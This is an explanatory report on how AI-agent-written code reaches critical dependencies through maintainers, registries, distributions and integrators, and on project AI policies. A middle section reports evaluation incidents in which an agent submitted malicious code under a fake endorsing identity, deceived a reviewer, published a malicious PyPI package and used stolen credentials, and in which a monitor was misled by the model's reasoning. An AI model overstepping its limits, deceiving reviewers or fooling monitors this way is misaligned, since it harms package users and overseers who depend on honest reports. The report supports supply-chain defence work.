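# Controlling AI-generated code at the point of distribution into critical software dependencies

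## How does a code change reach the software that depends on it?

Developers assemble most software from components that other people write and maintain. A photo application may take its image decoder from one project and its compression code from another, and both projects may need components from elsewhere. Any component that other software needs is a *dependency*. The project that develops it is the *upstream project*, and its *maintainers* are the people who can accept changes to the code or publish releases.

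*Distributors* stand between upstream projects and users. A *registry*, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a service from which developers install packages, and the upstream project usually publishes there itself. A *distribution*, such as Debian or Fedora Linux, is a curated collection in which packagers prepare and update other people's software. *Integrators*, which come after distributors, are companies and projects that build components into their own products.

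AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as writing code and submitting it to a project) now write a growing share of the changes to shared components. Contributors and maintainers can oversee these changes where they begin, and distributors and integrators could also oversee them later. The stakes are highest for *critical dependencies*, the components whose failure or compromise would affect a very large number of systems. What each group could usefully check depends on what reaches it, so it helps to follow one change from start to finish.

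### From a proposed fix to a release

Pleat is a hypothetical compression library written in C. Its maintainers also publish a JavaScript package that wraps the C code. Pleat 2.4.0 crashes when it opens an archive whose header gives a length of zero, and a user writes a four-line fix.

The fix goes to the project as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a code change. On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, contributors need very few privileges to send one. According to GitHub's help page *Pull requests*, anyone who can read a repository can copy it, if the owner allows copies, and then change the copy without the project's permission. The maintainer who reviews the pull request sees the *diff*, a comparison of the old files with the new ones, along with the contributor's description and the results of automated tests. She can refuse the change, ask for a better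 one or merge it. She can read all four lines of the fix, but she takes on trust that the tests exercise the code that matters and that the contributor understands the fix as well as the description suggests. The diff may not show whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change.

A review blocks a merge only if the project has set a rule requiring it to. Without such a rule, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, a reviewer's request for changes is only informational, and owners and administrators can merge without any approving review. GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests or those they assigned to its coding agent, Copilot. But a sole maintainer who writes a fix can still merge it into the main code without anyone else reading it.

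Hardly anyone outside the project runs a merged change before a maintainer makes a release. To make one, she marks a point in the recorded history with a *tag*, a name such as 2.4.1, and GitHub automatically offers archives of the repository's contents at that point. Only people with write permission can manage releases, according to GitHub's *About releases*, and they can attach up to 1,000 other files to each one. Pleat's maintainer attaches an archive that she prepared on her laptop, with the configuration scripts already generated, because packagers find it easier to build. A packager who downloads this archive sees a complete set of files and can decline to use them. Unless he compares them with the tagged repository, he is trusting her that they match it apart from the generated scripts.

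### Source and artifact

The maintainer reviewed source code. Most users will install something else.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) defines a package *artifact* as the file that a project publishes for one version and that users install. It may contain the source as the developers wrote it or the result of a transformation, such as compilation into instructions for a machine, or minification, which strips names and spacing to make the code smaller. Pleat's JavaScript package contains the C code in compiled form, so a fix that is four changed lines and a comment in the source appears in the artifact as scattered changed bytes in a file that nobody reads by eye.

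Differences of this kind are routine. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) describes an example in Vite, a tool for building websites. The npm package for one version of Vite contains files that are missing from the project's Git repository, the recorded history of its source. The registry's record for that version also omits the field that would identify the *commit*, the saved state of the source from which the package came. Neither fact points to anything wrong, but together they mean that reading the repository is not enough to know what the package contains.

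How easily a distributor can close that gap depends on who runs the build. Debian builds its packages on its own machines from signed source packages. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build the package themselves, on their own computers or on an outside automation service, and upload the finished file. Solarin and colleagues point out that the registry then has no authoritative record of how the file was built. In their data on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), 14.7 to 42.4 per cent of packages, depending on the registry, did not even have a valid link to a source repository.

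So a careful review of Pleat's four lines is evidence about the artifact only if somebody also establishes that the artifact came from the source containing those lines. A distributor who knows exactly which source an artifact came from may still not know whether that source is any good.

### Open registries and curated collections

To publish Pleat's JavaScript package, the maintainer needs an npm account, which anybody can open. She runs one command in the package's folder, and can use an ignore file to leave things out of the upload. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, the registry requires either two-factor authentication or an access token with permission to skip it. These requirements concern her credentials, so npm's users take it on trust that the uploaded file matches the repository.

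npm also offers an optional holding area, where a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. That gives Pleat's own maintainers a last chance to stop a release; it does not bring in a reader from outside the project.

*Categorizing package registries* (2025) groups npm with PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems and many other registries that don't review packages before publication, so a new package is live within seconds of the publish command. In *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, Holterhoff (2026) writes that such registries were originally designed as open catalogues. Names go to whoever claims them first, and users decide afterwards whom to trust based on download counts, GitHub stars or a maintainer's apparent reputation.

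Curated collections put another person between the author and the users. The table shows the sizes of the largest registries in August 2026, with three curated collections for comparison.

| Registry or collection | What it serves | Packages, August 2026 | Who lets a new package in |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 5,745,146 | The publisher, with an account |
| Go module proxy | Go | 2,281,772 | Nobody; the proxy copies modules from code-hosting sites |
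| Docker Hub | Container images (programs bundled with the system files they need) | 1,002,426 | The publisher, with an account |
| PyPI | Python | 928,948 | The publisher, with an account |
| NuGet | .NET | 840,288 | The publisher, with an account |
| Maven Central | Java | 615,793 | The publisher, after proving control of an internet domain |
| Packagist | PHP | 510,123 | The publisher, with an account |
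| crates.io | Rust | 325,536 | The publisher, with a GitHub account |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 211,106 | The publisher, with an account |
| nixpkgs | Software of all kinds | 153,297 | A committer who merges the proposal |
| CRAN | R, a language for statistics | 29,558 | The CRAN team |
| conda-forge | Software of all kinds, much of it scientific | 20,636 | A reviewer of the first submission |

npm alone holds about 37 times as many packages as nixpkgs, the largest curated collection in the table. The counts are of packages, and a single package may have hundreds of releases, so they understate what a distributor would face if it had to look at every change.

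The curated collections differ in when a second person reviews the work. At conda-forge, a newcomer submits a *recipe*, a metadata file that tells a build tool how to make the package, sometimes with accompanying scripts. After a reviewer approves it, the package gets its own repository and the submitter gets the right to change it, as conda-forge's *The life cycle of a package* describes. From then on the submitter can merge updates, which bots often propose when an upstream project makes a new release. conda-forge's pipelines build the artifact, a server runs some checks on it, and users can install it about 15 minutes later.

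Debian also reviews new packages more closely than updates. A dedicated team, independent since the start of 2026, checks that Debian may legally distribute each new package and that it meets the project's free-software guidelines and packaging policy, according to Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*. A package already in the collection goes back for review only if it starts to build additional binary packages, according to Debian's *Processing Times for the NEW Queue*. Pleat 2.4.1 builds the same ones as before, so it doesn't go back for review. The Debian packager who looks after Pleat can choose to compare the two releases file by file, and she can stop the update by not uploading it, but no colleague has to approve her upload.

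CRAN, the R archive, is stricter about artifacts and refuses compiled packages from maintainers. Its own people prepare them in automatic batches, which can take a day or two. The volunteers who run the archive also inspect first-time submissions by hand in a separate queue, according to R-universe's *CRAN incoming dashboard*.

In nixpkgs, the package collection behind the Linux distribution NixOS, a committer must merge every change, except for some updates that a bot can merge on behalf of the package's maintainer. The change a committer reviews can be very small. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) prints a typical recipe, for the system monitor htop. It gives the upstream repository, a version number and a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the downloaded source. For a simple update, a packager edits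 only the version and the hash, so Pleat's four lines do not appear in the diff. The hash guarantees that everybody who uses the recipe builds from the same files, but it does not show whether those files are safe.

Curation adds a person who can refuse a change, but that person may not read much of the code. *Categorizing package registries* reports that very few projects review source code systematically.

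### The product and the packages behind it

Suppose a company sells a backup service, and none of its developers has heard of Pleat. They installed an upload toolkit, the toolkit needs a package that handles archives, and that package needs Pleat. For the company, Pleat is a *transitive* dependency, one that its software needs only because another dependency does. The package manager, the program that fetches packages from the registry, installed Pleat without anyone at the company choosing it.

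ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses the npm package express as an example in its advice on package managers (ENISA, 2026). With express, a developer can set up a web server in about ten lines of code. Express directly requires around 27 other packages, and the complete installation contains 68 packages. Nearly 100,000 npm packages depend on express directly, and ENISA estimates that well over a million projects depend on it directly or indirectly.

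*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted dependencies for 50 popular projects in each of ten programming ecosystems. Java projects on Maven declared an average of 5.4 direct dependencies and pulled in 74.9 transitive ones. The averages were 30.9 and 52.8 for npm, and 4.2 and 6.1 for Python. Arafat concludes that Java multiplies dependencies the most, contrary to the common belief that JavaScript does. This ranking calls for some caution because the npm figures include tools that developers use only while writing the software, whereas the Maven figures cover what a program needs to compile and run. Maven's transitive counts also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 133.7, well above the mean. Even so, in most of the ten ecosystems, the average project had more transitive dependencies, which its developers did not choose, than direct ones.

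The company can stop the fix when it reviews changes to its *lockfile*, a list of the exact version of every installed package, including transitive ones. When a developer updates the toolkit, Pleat's entry changes from 2.4.0 to 2.4.1, and a colleague who reviews the update sees a new version number among dozens of others. GitHub can display which dependencies changed and whether the new versions have known vulnerabilities. The colleague could also download the artifact and look inside, but normally trusts that somebody upstream has done so. In ENISA's view, though, outside components become part of the trusted code once a company includes them, and should get scrutiny similar to the company's own code. For the ten-line web server, that would mean scrutinising 68 packages. ENISA also observes that a program may never run much of the code it installs, which gives a reviewer some grounds for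 choosing where to look first.

The last step is installing the update. The company's customers see a new version of the backup program and can postpone it, but they have almost no way to judge what is in it. The company's servers run Debian, which supplies a second copy of Pleat. Each copy gets the fix on its own schedule. If Debian's packager held 2.4.1 back, the npm copy would still update, so a distributor that refuses an update protects only its own users.

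People have long argued about who is responsible for software that passes through so many hands. Hackaday's *Linux Distributions And Who Is Responsible For The Software* sees a good case for holding the distribution responsible, since users got the program there and the upstream developer may have already fixed the bug in a version the distribution does not carry. That reasoning concerns bug reports and outdated versions, and does not settle who should have examined a change before it went out. Pleat's four lines passed through a contributor, a maintainer, a registry, a packager and a company, but only the contributor and the maintainer had any ordinary reason to read them. If an AI agent wrote those lines, at which of these steps should someone be responsible for them?

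## What has changed now that AI agents write and submit code?

An AI agent could have written Pleat's four-line fix, and the maintainer would have read it as she reads anyone else's. One such change is no great burden. She has trouble when agents make changes so easy to produce that she receives ten times as many. What would help her depends on what those changes are like.

Some submissions are poor, such as a patch for a crash that cannot happen or one that breaks another feature. These waste the maintainer's time and do nothing for Pleat, so she could reasonably limit who may submit or have a program reject the obvious failures. Competent changes are harder to deal with because Pleat benefits from them. If she turns them away, bugs stay in place, but if she wants to accept them, somebody has to read them all. A hostile change is made to look competent by someone who wants to use Pleat against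 the people who install it. A filter for bad code will probably let it through, and reducing the number of submissions won't help much because the attacker needs only one to succeed.

Counts of AI-written code don't separate these problems, but they do give an idea of how much of it is passing along the chain.

### How much code do agents write?

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million Git repositories. They used snapshots of the archive from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and looked for four kinds of trace:

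- a bot account that belongs to an agent and appears as the author of a commit;
- a standard phrase or co-author line in the message that accompanies a commit;
- the name of a tool after a developer's own name, such as "(aider)";
- a configuration file for an agent, which shows that somebody set the agent up but not which commits it wrote.

Excluding configuration files, over 320,000 commits a month were attributed to agents at the peak. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects had at least one such commit. Within those projects, the agents' share of commits (not counting conventional bots) rose from 1.6 per cent in December to 6.7 per cent in March.

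The total depends heavily on which traces one searches for. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a search for the bot account alone found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 snapshot. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched for the phrases and co-author lines, they found 850,157, about 30 times as many. This is still a minimum, because a developer can use an agent without leaving a trace.

They also compared their commits with AIDev, another team's catalogue of 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened. The two methods produce almost opposite rankings.

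| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex's work usually enters a project through a *squash merge*, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and drops the agent's name. Claude Code more often commits directly during a developer's own session. If Pleat's only maintainer asks Claude Code to write part of the next version, she can commit the result herself without an agent opening a pull request. A rule for outside contributors would not cover that code, although it goes into the same release.

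The detectors were tested against 495 hand-labelled items. Every bot-account match was correct. Message signatures were right 75 per cent of the time in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5 per cent in April 2026, so some commits are wrongly attributed. Comparisons between snapshots need more caution, because the archive keeps growing and recent commits are often missing from it. Most of the 180 million repositories are not critical to anyone. Replit, a service for building applications, commits its generated code automatically and accounts for over 300,000 of the commits in each of the two later snapshots.

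Nesbitt (2026) took the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries, traced them to 5,682 GitHub repositories and checked every non-merge commit in the year to 29 July 2026. He counted commits with an explicit marker of AI use: an agent as author, an AI co-author, an "Assisted-by" line naming an AI tool, or a tool's own form of attribution. Of 589,798 commits, 17,279 (2.93 per cent) had such a marker. The monthly rate rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026.

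Nearly all of the growth came from commits in which people declared that an AI tool had helped them. Their share rose from 0.08 to 4.92 per cent, while the share of commits with an agent as author began the year at 0.40 per cent and ended it at 0.41. The steepest rise, in February and March, came from Claude Code's co-author lines. Nesbitt found no comparable jump for other tools in those months, so the rise is unlikely to be because people became more willing to disclose AI use in general.

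The marked commits are spread very unevenly. Ten repositories produced 40.8 per cent of them, and only 687 of the 3,533 active repositories had any during the year. NuGet, the .NET registry, had the highest rate of the large ecosystems, at 6.84 per cent, but almost all of its marked commits came from organisations connected with Microsoft. Without those organisations, the rate falls to 0.88 per cent. A distributor that wanted to give agent-written changes extra attention would therefore find the declared ones concentrated in a small part of its collection.

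The choice of projects also had a large effect. RedMonk, an analyst firm, had counted AI authors and co-authors in fifteen large projects and found them in under one per cent of commits. Nesbitt got 0.54 per cent when he repeated the count without merges, and 3.57 per cent when he applied the same two tests to the critical packages over the same six months. Adding his other markers raised that only to 4.13 per cent. This small increase is consistent with the 30-fold gap for Claude Code, because RedMonk's tests already included co-author lines, which are among the traces that a search for bot accounts misses.

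Nobody knows how much use of coding agents goes undeclared. Nesbitt found 353 critical repositories with instruction files for coding agents, and 125 of them had no commit marked as agent-assisted all year. An instruction file doesn't prove that an agent wrote anything, but a distributor cannot assume that a person wrote unmarked code.

### From poor submissions to competent ones

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many large open-source projects, asked 234 contributors and maintainers about the quality of the pull requests their projects receive. Respondents estimated that about one in four was low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. These projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow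 reviews, so having more people has apparently not been enough to keep up. Their maintainers worry most about burnout, while those of smaller projects still worry most about code quality.

"Low-quality or AI-generated" is an unhelpful category because it groups an agent's sound patch with a useless one. The figures are also respondents' impressions, not counts of pull requests. They are decent evidence that maintainers feel overloaded, but weaker evidence of how much of that load is worthless.

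According to Zorz, roughly a third of the projects formally permit contributions made with AI, and a tenth prohibit them. The rest, more than half, have no written rules or have not finished them. Many maintainers rely on knowing the contributor or on reading the code, and about a quarter have no check for AI-assisted work. Three in four use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors.

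Six in ten contributors report that they read every line an AI tool writes for them and run thorough tests before they send it in. This could be consistent with the maintainers' complaints if a few careless people send a large share of the pull requests, but contributors also have an obvious reason to present themselves as careful. About one in five never mention that they used AI. Those who use AI say it cuts the time they spend writing code by roughly half, and the time they spend reviewing by somewhat less, though still more than 40 per cent.

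In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who maintains more than 300 projects, says he has seen an increase in careless AI pull requests. He also mentions that GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests entirely. Doing so would spare maintainers the poor submissions, but they would also lose any good ones that strangers might have sent.

Some evidence suggests that much agent-written code is competent, or at least that projects keep it. Khosravani and Mockus compared how often developers later reverted (undid) commits by agents and by people in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 per cent of the human ones. For Aider, a tool that developers run in a terminal, the rates were 0.17 and 0.90 per cent. OpenHands, an open-source agent, did worse than people, at 1.38 against 1.03 per cent. The comparison is not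 exact, because developers gave these agents more bug-fixing work. Developers also revert a commit only if somebody notices a problem, so a subtle flaw or a well-hidden backdoor would count here as a success.

Even a competent change from an agent can take longer to read. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 agent commits with 58 human commits from projects that used OpenHands. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for the human commits. The sample is small, so the ratio may not hold for other tools.

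The experience of curl, a widely used data transfer program, suggests how quickly the problem can shift from worthless AI-generated vulnerability reports to the number of good ones. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project as overwhelmed by worthless reports. Geerling includes a complaint that people argued at length that they had found something critical but rarely wrote a fix. By April 2026, according to Zorz, Stenberg said that these reports had stopped and that curl was receiving a growing number of "really good security reports", almost all made with the help of AI.

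Curl's experience is with security reports, which identify possible flaws without changing the code, so it doesn't show that pull requests have improved in the same way. It does suggest that better AI work won't necessarily reduce maintainers' work. Stenberg could close a worthless report once he recognized it, but a good one requires a fix and a new release, which distributors then have to pass on.

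### A pull request that a maintainer refused

None of these studies measured how many submissions are hostile. The clearest evidence that an agent can produce a hostile submission comes from two security tests in which agents acted against real targets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

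In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent sent a pull request with malicious code to a public open-source project. Excerpts from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), indicate that the agent had mistaken the project for part of its exercise. The agent submitted the code from one GitHub account and set up another, under an invented developer's name, to endorse it.

A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork, a network scanner. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed the pull request and posted a warning that it contained malware. Both the agent's accounts replied that the code was harmless, in enough detail that Demir wondered whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by it. myNetwork's creator then rejected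 the change for security reasons.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code. But Reuters reports that the first public warning came from a stranger whom the project had not asked to review anything, which makes the safeguard look more fragile. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

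The test conditions were unusual. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

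AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot estimate how likely they are elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic nevertheless found serious overreach and dishonesty in the model's conduct. What the agent believed made little practical difference to myNetwork's creator, because the pull request was real and merging it would have put malicious code into the project.

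Human attackers have also tried to talk maintainers into accepting malicious code, but agents could reduce the labour involved. An agent can invent a second reviewer and keep an argument going for hours without a person writing the messages. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher quoted by Carrier Management, expects that agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts.

### A package that nobody had to approve

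In the other test, an agent published malicious code. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

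Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a PyPI package that did not exist. It made a malicious package and published it under that name on the real registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

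The package was available for less than an hour, according to a correction Anthropic (2026) made on 10 September. Anthropic had reported roughly one hour in July, then about 90 minutes when it first published a fuller assessment in September. It did not disclose the date of the incident, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026).

In the September assessment, Anthropic says it believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to see whether they are dangerous. The count is therefore not evidence that ordinary developers installed it. It is still a little disconcerting that a system meant to examine suspicious packages gave the model a way into a live database.

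Anthropic also changed its explanation of the model's behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic took this largely at face value. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless.

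Two experiments supported the new view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, or in about 1 per cent of cases. The researchers also restarted the run from two earlier points with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged this possibility more often but was about as likely to go ahead. When the data included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route.

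In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation, and considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

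The two tests had different faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models had internet access by accident in Anthropic's test and by deliberate choice in AISI's. Both organisations ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on its publicly available Fable 5 model would have blocked the PyPI attack. That is reassuring about users of Anthropic's public products, but a registry cannot tell whether the agent behind an upload has safeguards.

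Another of Anthropic's results matters for the many maintainers who use AI to vet submissions. Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors, which examines records after the fact, would have caught the attack. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only around 1 per cent of the model's actions, because references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permissible. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Similarly, the agent's explanations on myNetwork's page nearly led Demir to abandon a correct judgement. Reviewers, whether human or AI, might do well to examine a change before reading its author's explanation.

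The attempts also entered the supply chain at different points. myNetwork's creator had to approve the pull request before it could reach a release, so one refusal was enough to stop it and nothing had to be recalled. On PyPI, the agent needed only an account and a file to publish. It had written the whole package itself, so there was no upstream maintainer to reject the code, and only the registry could block it before people installed it. The registry removed the package only after other people's machines had begun to run it.

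## Why put oversight with distributors and not with contributors?

Most rules about AI-written code apply when somebody submits a change to a project. This is sensible because a maintainer is already reading the change, the contributor can still answer questions, and nobody depends on the code yet. If these rules worked against every kind of submission, distributors would have little reason to add their own checks.

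### Rules for people who submit code

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it.

The permission usually has conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8 per cent require contributors to disclose AI use. The rules are also new. Of 92 separate policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

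Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has one of the older bans. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions created with the help of AI language tools, as the developer Michał Górny announced. The council could reconsider if someone showed that a particular tool raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. The NetBSD operating system project presumes that code from a language model is legally suspect, and its developers need the core team's written approval to commit any. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, voted by 358 to 144 to ban AI-written projects from the site (Holwerda, 2026, *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*).

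Some measures restrict who may contribute instead of which tools they may use. GitHub lets a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or block newcomers for up to six months. Other projects require someone to vouch for a newcomer first. In 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project's trusted participants keep a list of who may contribute.

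Such restrictions are still unusual. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures against poor AI submissions. Of these, 48.4 per cent consisted of closing pull requests aggressively, 20.8 per cent of banning users, and 13.8 per cent of refusing fully autonomous agents.

These measures can give a maintainer some relief. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the rules of 67 prominent projects in *To Ban or not to Ban?* and point out that code has become easier to generate but no easier to review. But a rule that reduces how much a maintainer has to read does not make the remaining changes safe.

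### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel project tried having contributors disclose their use of AI. The idea came from a 2025 maintainers' meeting, after which the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the rule down but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the first version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line to each AI-assisted patch, naming the agent and its model version.

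In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for *large language model*, the kind of model behind coding agents). He thought naming products gave their makers free advertising and maintainers little information. The project adopted the shorter form, but at least one maintainer had been deleting the tags before applying patches. In a parallel exchange quoted by Stoakes (2026), the developer Vlastimil Babka wrote that the project could not enforce the rule because people could deny having used AI.

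By October, Levin himself was proposing to drop the tag. About 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits for the coming Linux 7.3 carried it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others left the tag out on purpose, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it.

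By early November, the Linux kernel's instructions no longer included the requirement. The kernel still allows only people to sign off a patch, and whoever does so must review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. This arrangement has the advantage of not depending on finding out who wrote what.

Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now prefer to have this explained in the cover letter, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The cover letter introduces a set of patches on the mailing list and doesn't normally become part of the individual commits, so a packager who receives the finished source would have to search old mailing list messages to learn what the kernel's reviewers knew. LPAR, a blog hostile to the change, complains that people who later find a serious defect will have trouble telling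 whether it came from AI-generated code.

### Debian's vote

Debian's developers decided their own rule by ballot. They debated from 23 July to 13 August 2026 and voted from 15 to 28 August. Debian (2026) counted 425 votes from 1,045 eligible developers. Voters ranked eight proposals and "None of the above". The counting method selects the option that beats every other in a head-to-head comparison, if there is one.

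The table summarises the proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Its last column gives the number of voters who preferred each proposal to "None of the above", followed by the number who preferred "None of the above".

| Option | What it would do | Disclosure of AI use | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban | Forbid AI-assisted contributions in Debian's Social Contract, its statement of founding principles | Not needed under a ban | 144–257 |
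| 2. Allow with conditions | Allow them if contributors understand the work, check its licensing and answer for it | Expected for substantial use | 267–139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask contributors to avoid AI, and require people to write all messages to other people themselves | Required | 176–230 |
| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | Make the submitter solely responsible | Expected | 259–146 |
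| 5. Responsible use | Apply the existing standards, whatever the tool | Encouraged | 281–126 |
| 6. Cautious approach | Encourage contributors to avoid AI where practical | Encouraged | 276–133 |
| 7. Created by humans | Ban AI output but allow AI for research and criticism | Not needed under a ban | 213–192 |
| 8. Avoid on climate grounds | State a position against AI use, without a ban | Appreciated | 225–176 |

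Option 5 won. The ban in option 1 needed three votes in favour for each vote against, because it would have amended the Social Contract, but it did not get even a simple majority. Option 3 also failed. Option 2 came closest, losing to option 5 by 203 votes to 148. Both permitted AI use, and the clearest difference was that option 2 expected disclosure while option 5 only encouraged it.

Under the adopted text, Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before adding it to the collection. They remain responsible for its quality and for whether Debian may legally distribute it. They should not give confidential material, such as details of undisclosed security flaws, to outside AI services without explicit authorisation. Anyone who plans automated changes to many packages should first seek the project's agreement, and a person should oversee the automation and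 answer for its results. Debian took no position on whether anyone can hold copyright in AI output.

Few of these duties are new. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, notes that Debian added no new checkpoint and that its reviewers still have only the diff to judge by.

The vote also concerned Debian's own work, not the software it packages. Options 1, 4 and 7 explicitly excluded upstream code, and Option 8 acknowledged that a distribution cannot really impose an AI policy on other projects. The winning text does not mention upstream code. It warns against "uploading AI-generated material without appropriate human review", which one could stretch to cover a new upstream release, but the surrounding passage is about what contributors produce for Debian.

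So if Debian's packager uses an agent to rewrite the script that builds Pleat, she has to understand and test the script. But if an agent wrote the four-line fix in Pleat itself, the resolution doesn't clearly require her to read it. Gentoo's much stricter rule has the same limit, since it still lets packagers add software whose developers use AI. Even a total ban in the form of option 1 would have allowed that fix.

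A distribution that wanted no agent-written code would have to choose its components on that basis. AlpineBSD, a new operating system that promises not to use AI-generated code, takes its kernel and C library from NetBSD, according to Slashdot's *AlpineBSD Announced* (2026). To exclude agent-written code, an established collection with tens of thousands of packages would have to replace much of the software people use it for.

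### Why these rules bind mainly the honest

Code doesn't carry reliable marks of who wrote it. The proposers of Debian's ban admitted that enforcement could be difficult and described the ban as a statement of intent that they trusted colleagues to follow. Projects also disagree about which marks they want. Some require an "Assisted-by" line, as Hora and colleagues note, while others forbid the co-author line that certain agents add by default. A contributor who removes that line to comply also removes a trace that a distributor might have searched for.

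A disclosure rule brings extra scrutiny to careful contributors who follow it, but usually not to careless ones who ignore it. Hostile contributors have a strong reason to lie. In the AISI incident, the agent invented a second developer to endorse its code, so a required "Assisted-by" line probably would not have stopped it.

Restrictions on newcomers are harder to evade, but they don't stop an attacker who takes over an established account. In September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug, two very widely used npm packages, into giving up his login details, and then published malicious versions under his name without needing to open a pull request. Patient attackers can also get around vouching by earning trust. The person or group behind the name Jia Tan did useful work on the compression project xz for about two years, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor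 in its 2024 releases.

A case at Void Linux, a volunteer-run distribution, gives some idea of how burdensome enforcing an authorship rule can be. Void Linux allows AI tools for research and learning, but everything in a contribution must originate with the contributor, including comments and pull request descriptions. Contributors must also disclose all use of AI.

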